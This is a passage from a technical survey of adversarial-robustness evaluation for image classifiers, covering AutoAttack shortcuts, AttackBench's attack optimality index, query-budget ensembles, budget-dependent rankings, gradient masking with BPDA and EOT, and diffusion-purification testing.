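*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortens the test by omitting FAB, running fewer steps and using a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Leaving out FAB and three quarters of the images would alone reduce the computation to about 18% of a full test's. The paper reports robust accuracy about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's and attributes this to borderline images on which the shorter attacks fail. This may be right, but the 2,500 images could also happen to be slightly easier than the rest, which would raise the score of every network tested on them.

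Cutting the test to a single attack is riskier. On the WideResNet, APGD with cross-entropy broke 28.6% of images using 196 queries each, 3.6 points less than the full set broke. The gap can be much larger with plain PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a fast single-step method had 51.31% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

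*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack left little to compare. Most of its networks had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of these to below 10% accuracy. A smaller ε could also have separated them. The paper also cites a complaint that AutoAttack changes images so much that its adversarial examples are easy to detect. But the tester limits the size of the change by setting ε, so this is mainly an objection to the choice of ε.

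Liu and colleagues replaced APGD in the full AutoAttack set with SDM, their attack that changes its loss in stages. On their CIFAR-10 networks, the new combination increased the share of images misclassified by an average of 0.41 percentage points over standard AutoAttack. The gain is small, but it means AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures for those networks were too high by at least that much on average.

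## Measuring attack strength and spending a query budget

High robust accuracy can come from a strong classifier or from weak attacks, and you can't tell which from the number alone. Without a proof, the only way to show that an attack is weak is to run another one that succeeds where the first failed.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score attacks. It compares each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks on the same network.

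### The attack frontier and the optimality index

The tester runs every attack in the pool on the same images and keeps the smallest distance found for each image:

d*(x) = min over all attacks a of d_a(x)

The robustness curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce. An attack's own curve lies on the frontier or above it. To compare whole curves, Cinà and colleagues use the area under them. Scionis and colleagues call this area AUREC:

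AUREC_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

Here ρ_a(ε) is robust accuracy under attack a, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is then

AOI_a = (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC_a) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC*)

where ρ(0) is accuracy on unaltered images and AUREC* is the area under the frontier. The product ρ(0) · ε_min is the area left by an attack that finds nothing, so such an attack has an AOI of 0. An attack whose curve coincides with the frontier has an AOI of 1, or 100%.

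Take five pictures that the classifier gets right, and a pool of two attacks:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε_min = 0.05. Each area is the average distance, with distances above 0.05 counted as 0.05. The areas are 0.028 for A, 0.030 for B and 0.026 for the frontier. A's AOI is therefore (0.05 − 0.028)/(0.05 − 0.026), or about 92%, and B's is about 83%.

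The index depends heavily on the most resistant picture, because that picture sets ε_min. If picture 5 needed a change of 0.20 under both attacks and everything else stayed the same, A's AOI would rise to 98.6% and B's to 97.2%, although both attacks would miss the frontier by exactly as much as before. A score's distance from 100% is therefore more informative than the score itself, and scores are best compared only on the same network.

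Weak attacks can also score well above zero. In AttackBench, the single-step attack FGSM had an AOI of 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, using about 60 queries per image to try different budgets.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original code. These cover only about 20 different attacks, because several libraries often contain the same attack and the total counts an implementation once for each norm (6 in ℓ0, 21 in ℓ1, 42 in ℓ2 and 33 in ℓ∞). They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set. For four ImageNet networks, they dropped many of the weaker implementations and ran 35 on 5,000 images.

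Each attack can use at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the network counts the forward and backward passes. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient for every pass, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change from the run, because some implementations return the last image they tried even when an earlier one was better.

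Fixed-budget attacks need a value of ε, so the benchmark runs them ten times per image, with about 200 queries each time. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then does a binary search between them.

The table shows the leading attacks, with their AOI averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks. APGD-T is APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

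| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-T, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGD-T |

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and none of them uses a fixed step size.

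σ-zero's high score needs some caution. The ℓ0 pool had only six implementations and σ-zero was far ahead of the rest, so it mostly set the frontier by itself. A score of 98.4% there shows that the other five rarely beat it, and says little about how close it came to the true minimum.

The same attack could score very differently depending on the implementation. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD code had an AOI of 90.9%, and the ART library's version had 26%. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. The extra starts used up the queries faster, so the search often ended before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

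This gap comes partly from the benchmark's rules. In an ordinary test at a single ε, with no tight query limit, extra restarts can only help. The two programs may also differ in more than their restarts, since the original code here is the APGD variant built for ℓ1, while the paper lists ART's version as plain APGD. In ℓ∞, where no special variant is involved, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%. The comparison is good evidence that default settings can ruin an attack under a query limit, but it doesn't show that earlier tests with ART overstated robustness by a similar amount.

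On ImageNet, the original APGD code did much worse than the version in another library, AdvLib, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, compared with AdvLib's 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

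They also found programming errors. For example, one library's version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and another library's version of FMN crashed when run with the ℓ0 norm. A tester who takes an attack from a library should probably first run it on a network with a well-known result.

### Dividing a query budget

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so a tester does better to combine several. If queries are limited, the tester also has to decide how many to give each attack.

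Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, proposed AutoAE, a greedy method for building an attack ensemble at a single ε. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. An attack adds nothing on an image that is already broken, so its contribution never increases as the ensemble grows. Liu, Peng and Tang use this to prove that the ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same total number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble. AutoAE lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 of 45 RobustBench networks, though most of the reductions in ℓ∞ were less than 0.1 percentage points.

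In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues apply the greedy idea to whole curves. They first ran minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, PDPGD and their own APGD-min, on 17 training networks. Each attack had an untargeted run, runs aimed at nine wrong classes and, where supported, five random restarts. They recorded the smallest distance found during each run of up to 1,000 queries. These records let them calculate the AOI of any combination of runs without attacking the networks again.

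The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to any higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in AOI, averaged over the training networks, by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the total budget is used up or no change raises the AOI.

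Suppose run A already has 100 queries and the AOI is 80%. Raising A to 1,000 queries would add 10 points to the AOI, or about 0.011 per query. Giving run B its first 100 queries would add 8 points, or 0.08 per query. The algorithm selects B because it adds more per query, although A would add more in total.

The algorithm also gives queries to a restart only if the attack's basic run already has some, and it never gives a run aimed at a less likely class more queries than a run aimed at a more likely class. Scionis and colleagues describe the algorithm as a heuristic and don't claim a guarantee like AutoAE's.

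Allocations never shrink as the budget grows, so the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image are nested. A tester can run the smallest one and later extend it without repeating any work. These budgets don't include the queries needed to build the ensembles. In ℓ2, the full pool takes about 95 runs, or 95,000 queries per image for each training network.

The ensembles differ a lot between norms. At 12,000 queries, targeted runs receive 4,700 queries in ℓ2 but only 100 in ℓ∞ and none in ℓ1, where restarts take most of the budget.

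### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 held-out networks, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 points between the training and held-out networks, so the allocations don't seem to overfit the training networks. But nine of the 13 held-out networks come from the same paper or code collection as one of the training networks, so the two sets aren't fully independent.

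The table compares the AOI of the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack's on the held-out networks.

| Norm | Ensemble equal or better | Average gain in AOI | Largest gain in AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 1.1 points | 2.05 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 2.4 points | 4.75 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 0.3 points | 0.95 points |

The gains in ℓ∞ are very small, even though the number of wins is similar to that in the other two norms. The gains in ℓ2 are substantial. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack's AOI was 93.67% and the ensemble's was 98.42%, so the ensemble closed three quarters of AutoAttack's gap to the frontier.

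Two features of the comparison could distort these figures. The first is that AutoAttack is not in the pool. If AutoAttack finds a smaller change than every attack in the pool, the frontier doesn't move. This has little effect on which method wins, as the difference between the two scores shows:

AOI_ensemble − AOI_AutoAttack = (AUREC_AutoAttack − AUREC_ensemble) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC*)

The frontier affects the scores only through the denominator and the point where the areas stop. But leaving out AutoAttack can make both methods look closer to the best possible result than they are. Adding its successes to the pool could lower the frontier, which would increase the denominator and usually reduce both scores. The ensembles' average of 99.57% in ℓ∞ therefore means that they nearly match the pool's results, including any errors in them.

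The pool also contains only gradient attacks, so on a network with misleading gradients the ensemble could fail badly and still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully test such defences. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

Second, AutoAttack has no complete curve of its own. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per network, nine taken from percentiles of the frontier's distances and one at the standard ε, and joined the results with straight lines. Suppose robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.02 and 40% at ε = 0.04. A straight line gives an area of 0.010 under the curve between those two values, but the true area could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.012.

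If AutoAttack's true curve lies below the line, the method overstates the area under it and understates AutoAttack's AOI, which favours the ensembles; a curve above the line has the opposite effect. The first case seems more likely at large budgets, where a few very resistant images often give the curve a long tail. A bias of a few tenths of a point would be enough to explain the average gain in ℓ∞.

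The results at the standard budgets, which need no interpolation, suggest that the ensembles' advantage in ℓ2 and ℓ1 is real. In ℓ2, robust accuracy on the held-out networks was 1.5 points lower on average under the ensembles than under AutoAttack. On the ImageNet network with the largest gain in AOI, it was 15.5% under the ensembles and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ1, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks, with an average improvement of 0.6 points.

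In ℓ∞, AutoAttack had a slight edge at the standard budget. The ℓ∞ network with the largest gain in AOI, 0.95 points, had 53.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under the ensemble. The ensemble may be stronger at other budgets on this network, or the straight lines may have produced the gain. It seems safest to call ℓ∞ a draw.

Comparing the methods by AOI favours the ensembles, because the greedy algorithm maximises AOI, while comparing them at a single chosen ε favours AutoAttack, which searches at that ε. A tester who needs only one ℓ∞ figure therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. For a whole curve, the ensembles need far fewer queries. If the nine percentiles are evenly spaced, running AutoAttack at those budgets would take roughly 45,000 queries per image at the rates Scionis and colleagues measured, although testing the budgets in increasing order would reduce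 this considerably.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The robustness curves of two classifiers can cross, so the classifier that is more robust at a small ε may be less robust at a larger one. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting whole curves partly for this reason. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example with four small CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with PGD in ℓ∞. The table shows their robust accuracy.

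| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use. PGD may have missed more adversarial examples on some of these networks than on others, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the reversal between the first two rows.

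Risse and colleagues also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can flip any number of times as the budget changes. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one budget.

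Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank their 30 networks at different budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all 10 ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

These counts probably overstate the problem for budgets near the standard one. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones it can depend on a handful of images still classified correctly. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order reversed above the standard budget.

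### An index for defences

To avoid choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves under the ensemble. The curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier. It belongs to an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The index divides a network's area by the frontier's:

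DOI = AUREC_network / AUREC_frontier

Both areas extend to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. No network's distance on any image exceeds this budget, so each area is an average distance. The denominator is the same for every network in the comparison, so ranking networks by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by the mean distance that the attacks found.

A mean can hide the part of the curve that matters most to a user. Suppose the attacks find these distances for two networks on three pictures:

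| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | DOI | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 57% | 100% |
| Network Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 71% | 33% |

Y has the higher DOI because one picture is very resistant to attack. However, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can fool Y on the other two pictures and can't fool X on any of the three.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks has a DOI of 60.4%, slightly above the 59.5% of one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. But under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 0.5, the first network has 58.9% robust accuracy and the second has 71.1%. The first network makes up the difference by being more robust at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a network is stronger against small changes or large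 ones, and they advise testers to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

The DOI therefore still involves a choice of ε. It weights all budgets equally up to the end of the frontier, which depends on the most resistant image in the comparison. Very large budgets may also be an unfair test. Risse and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes that differ by only 0.27 in ℓ∞. With a budget of 0.135, an attacker could turn either picture into their midpoint, so no classifier could be robust on both. This applies only to the closest pairs, but it shows that resistance to ever larger changes eventually stops being desirable.

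Failed attacks can also distort the index. If the attacks greatly overestimate the distance for a few images, the mean rises, whereas robust accuracy at one ε can change by at most the share of images affected.

Scionis and colleagues report that the networks ranked in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset. This suggests that a smaller query budget may be enough to rank networks, but close agreement is expected because the larger ensembles contain all the runs of the smaller ones.

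They also suggest using the 4,000-query ensemble to reject weak candidates early. More queries can only lower a candidate's curve, so if its 4,000-query curve is already below an established network's 12,000-query curve, it would also be below it under the 12,000-query ensemble. This doesn't prove that the candidate is truly less robust, because a stronger attack could also lower the established network's curve, perhaps by more.

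## Defences that defeat standard tests

The design of a defence often causes gradient masking, whether or not its developers intended it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace the masking to three causes and give a remedy for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step without a useful derivative | the gradient is zero, missing or wrong | use a differentiable stand-in for that step on the backward pass |
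| Randomness at test time | one gradient reflects only one random draw | average the gradients over many draws |
| A long computation at test time | the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back to the picture | differentiate carefully through the whole process, or find a way around it |

### Steps without a useful derivative

Many defences try to remove the attacker's change by altering the image before classifying it, for example by rounding its pixel values or compressing it as a JPEG. Rounding leaves PGD with a zero gradient almost everywhere.

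Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. If the step returns nearly the same image it received, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

Suppose a defence rounds both values of a picture to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before running the toy classifier with score 3a − b − 1. The table shows PGD with this kind of BPDA, using the same budget (0.11) and step size (0.04) as before.

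| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.4 |

The first two steps do not change the score, but the third makes it jump below zero. With the true gradient, PGD would have stayed at the starting point.

The replacement should usually apply only to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

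Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), or 80% with adversarial training. The BPDA attack, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1 when computing gradients, lowered these figures to 0% and 30%.

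Adversarial training alone scored 47%, better than when it was combined with the encoding. The developers had trained the combined network against their own attack, which was too weak to find many adversarial examples, so the network did not learn to resist a stronger one.

### Randomness at test time

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify a picture. Suppose a defence deletes either a or b at random, doubles the other value and then runs the toy classifier. The score is 6a − 1 on half the runs and −2b − 1 on the other half. Its gradient is therefore (6, 0) or (0, −2), with a zero for the deleted value. Their average, (3, −1), is the gradient of the average score.

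Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking randomised defences. At each step of the attack, the tester runs the defence several times, computes a gradient for each run and follows the average. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 100 runs reduces the error to about a tenth of that from a single run.

Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence, sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random. Its original evaluation used only a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 by averaging ten gradients at each step and correcting a numerical problem in the gradient calculation.

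Another defence rescales an ImageNet picture to a random size and adds a random border. In the developers' strongest test, which used a small fixed set of sizes and borders, accuracy was 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try every combination because it samples new sizes and borders at each step. It lowered accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs.

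Testers can combine BPDA with EOT to attack a defence that is both random and non-differentiable. One group of developers proposed several ways to process ImageNet pictures, including rebuilding each picture from small patches of clean images, which has both properties. The strongest versions had over 60% accuracy in the original tests and 0% under the combined attack.

### Long computations at test time

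A purification defence tries to turn an altered picture back into a normal one before classifying it. This can take many passes through a network, and the gradient has to travel back through all of them. Over 100 passes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 5 billion if each pass multiplies it by 0.8, and grows by a factor of about 80 million if each multiplies it by 1.2.

PixelDefend purifies each input before classification by searching nearby for the image with the highest probability under a generative model. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole purification process, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend by treating purification as the identity function on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

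An attacker can also avoid a long computation by searching only among pictures that the purifier would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces its input with a similar picture from a network that generates digits. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect purifier would return unchanged, but the real purifier changed them enough to make the attack fail. BPDA partly broke the defence, succeeding on 45% of MNIST pictures.

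### From masked gradients to adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The other two were versions of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

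After this, far more developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

These tests were still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, in most cases to that of a comparable network without the defence. They chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so the 13 are not a random sample, but the paper includes every defence they originally selected. Before publishing, they contacted the developers of all 13. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

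Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the original ones, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better loss. The work consisted mainly of finding out why an attack failed and changing it accordingly:

- **Attack the whole defence.** An attack that leaves out a preprocessing step may find pictures that this step then repairs.
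- **Find the part that matters.** A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those can be enough.
- **Check the loss.** A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect optimiser can end with a correctly classified picture.
- **Match another picture's features.** This helps against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker takes a normal picture of another class and alters the original until an inner layer of the network responds to both in the same way.
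- **Try a different search.** If the loss is hard to differentiate, an attack that uses only the logits or the label may optimise it better.

### Warning signs

Some symptoms of masked gradients are easy to check automatically. Athalye and colleagues list five:

1. A single-step attack finds more errors than a multi-step attack.
2. A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box attack.
3. Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε.
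4. Random changes within the budget cause errors on pictures where a gradient attack found none.
5. A much larger ε does not cause many more errors.

Some test results would be impossible if the white-box attack always found an adversarial example when one existed. For instance, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give all these identical images the same label, so its true accuracy at this budget is at most 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. An attack that leaves accuracy at 30% must have missed some adversarial examples.

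The second sign appeared in the developers' own test of thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. RobustBench automates the same comparison between black-box and white-box attacks in its warning about Square Attack.

The absence of all five signs proves much less than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report a trend of treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network. They argue that the list cannot be conclusive because the five signs do not cover every kind of masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

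### Finding out why an attack failed

The five signs show that something is wrong but often not what to fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with six indicators, each measured during a single attack and paired with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its calculation fails | BPDA |
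| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by at least 10%, on average, at a tiny distance from the picture | averaging, as in EOT |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one | return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still gave at least 1% of the total improvement | more steps or a larger step size |
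| Transfer failure | the altered picture fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even without a limit on the change | a different loss |

The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone to understand the defence, and Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to automate.

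Silent success is an ordinary programming fault. It affected the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be less robust than claimed. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence, first under an attack like the one in the original paper, then under two standard attacks, and then after the repairs.

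| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
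| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the seven defences, the better version of APGD lowered accuracy to within two points of the repaired attack's result. On the other three, the repairs lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 50 points. These three defences have noisy, random or non-differentiable parts, which a tester would expect to make a standard attack fail.

Repairs to the attack on k-winners-take-all included averaging the loss over 2,000 slightly altered copies of each image, so averaging also helps against deterministic networks with a very jagged loss surface. The attack on ensemble diversity needed only more steps. The original evaluation used 10 steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%.

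The DLR loss, which did best on average in the AutoAttack study, was much weaker than cross-entropy against the two defences that detect and reject suspicious images. With deep neural rejection, the logits often became almost equal far from normal images, which made the denominator of the loss extremely small. The loss was then no longer useful for guiding the attack.

These experiments show that the indicators can explain already known failures, which is easier than finding unknown ones. False alarms may also be a problem. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD against six published robust networks, with no limit on how much the attack could change an image. The attack failed on all ten test images for one network and on two to five of ten for the others, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

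This conclusion seems too strong for the other five networks, which are on RobustBench. A search without a limit can get stuck far from the original picture, in a region that is irrelevant to a budget of 8/255. RobustBench's Square Attack check had also found signs of serious masking in almost none of its entries. The indicator is a good reason to try another attack, but it does not show that the measured accuracy is far from the true value.

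### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, usually in order to generate new ones. Developers can also use it to clean a picture before classification. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes the standard method, from Nie and colleagues, in two stages:

1. Add random noise to the picture, up to a level chosen in advance.
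2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, then classify the result.

The noise should drown out the attacker's small change while leaving the main content of the picture recognisable. Nie and colleagues supported this idea by proving that adding more noise to normal and adversarial pictures steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference, between their distributions.

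The divergence between the original and the altered picture does not have to reach zero at the noise level that the defence uses. In the simplest case, one picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each value, the divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where δ is the alteration. Doubling the noise reduces this to a quarter. Enough noise to make it negligible would also hide the picture's content. The proof explains why purification weakens attacks, but it does not guarantee that the defence classifies any particular picture correctly.

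*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that part of the attacker's change can survive in the noisy picture and reappear in the cleaned one. Some variants start from random noise instead of the noisy picture and use the input only as a guide, but they are slow because they compute a gradient at every cleaning step.

Diffusion purification is hard to test because it is random and takes many steps. If purification takes 100 steps, and an attack takes 100 steps with 20 random runs at each, attacking one image requires 200,000 forward passes through the diffusion model, plus the backward passes. Approximating the gradient or averaging over fewer runs reduces the computation, but either can make the defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take longer does not make a defence more robust.

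Later evaluations found that the original tests had overstated robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one that recommended PGD with EOT and full gradients and estimated robust accuracy at 46.84%. Another reported 45.83%. The close agreement is reassuring, but both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat the randomness. Suppose a defence misclassifies an altered picture on 30% of runs. A test that runs the defence once will count the picture as robust 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit the same picture ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker must succeed in all ten runs, as in some of the 2018 tests, the chance is less than one in 100,000. Each of these rules is valid but measures something different, so robust accuracy for a random defence means little unless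 the tester states which rule was used.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes this debate as unresolved. RobustBench avoids it by excluding random classifiers.

*TARO* (2026) also warns about purifiers that clean a picture by solving an optimisation problem. These purifiers compute their own gradients, so a correct attack needs second derivatives to account for how those gradients change with the picture. With default settings, the software may treat the purifier's gradients as constants and drop the second derivatives without reporting an error.

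The toy classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the purifier takes one gradient step that moves a 90% of the way towards a typical value and leaves b alone. A change in a then changes its purified value by only a tenth as much, so the correct gradient of the score is (0.3, −1). If the software treats the purifier's step as a constant, it returns (3, −1) instead. An ℓ2 attacker who follows this gradient mostly changes a, where the purifier undoes 90% of the change. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker needs a change about 1.7 times as long as with the correct gradient.

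Averaging over random runs does not correct this error, because every run omits the same terms. *TARO* therefore argues that a proper test needs both repeated sampling and correct gradients through the whole process. This standard is demanding but hard to fault, since leaving out either one weakens the attack and makes the defence look more robust than it is.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines information from an image at several scales. Earlier defences that combined similar techniques had failed, but this one came with better evidence. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was high, but not implausibly high.

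When an attacker made large changes to a picture to fool the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, the changes looked meaningful to a person, whereas on many undefended networks they look like noise. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that this seemed convincing because it suggested that attacks could follow the defence's gradients successfully, and that the classifier relied on features people would recognise, as robust networks often do.

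The same paper found that the original tests did suffer from gradient masking, and that the defence was much less robust than its developers had claimed. The large, meaningful changes had been weak evidence because gradients can be useful over long distances and still misdirect an attack confined to a small budget. The 2020 study of 13 defences had already shown this with ME-Net, which also produced changes that people could interpret but had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks.

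A plausible AutoAttack result may attract less suspicion than an extreme one, even when masking has inflated it.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Later work has tested this claim in two ways.

One way to test a defence that defeats standard tests is to search automatically through many possible attacks. Adaptive AutoAttack, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries different loss functions and settings for each defence. Pintor and colleagues report that it beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Such a search can save a tester a lot of trial and error, but it can only find attacks that can be built from the components its designers included.

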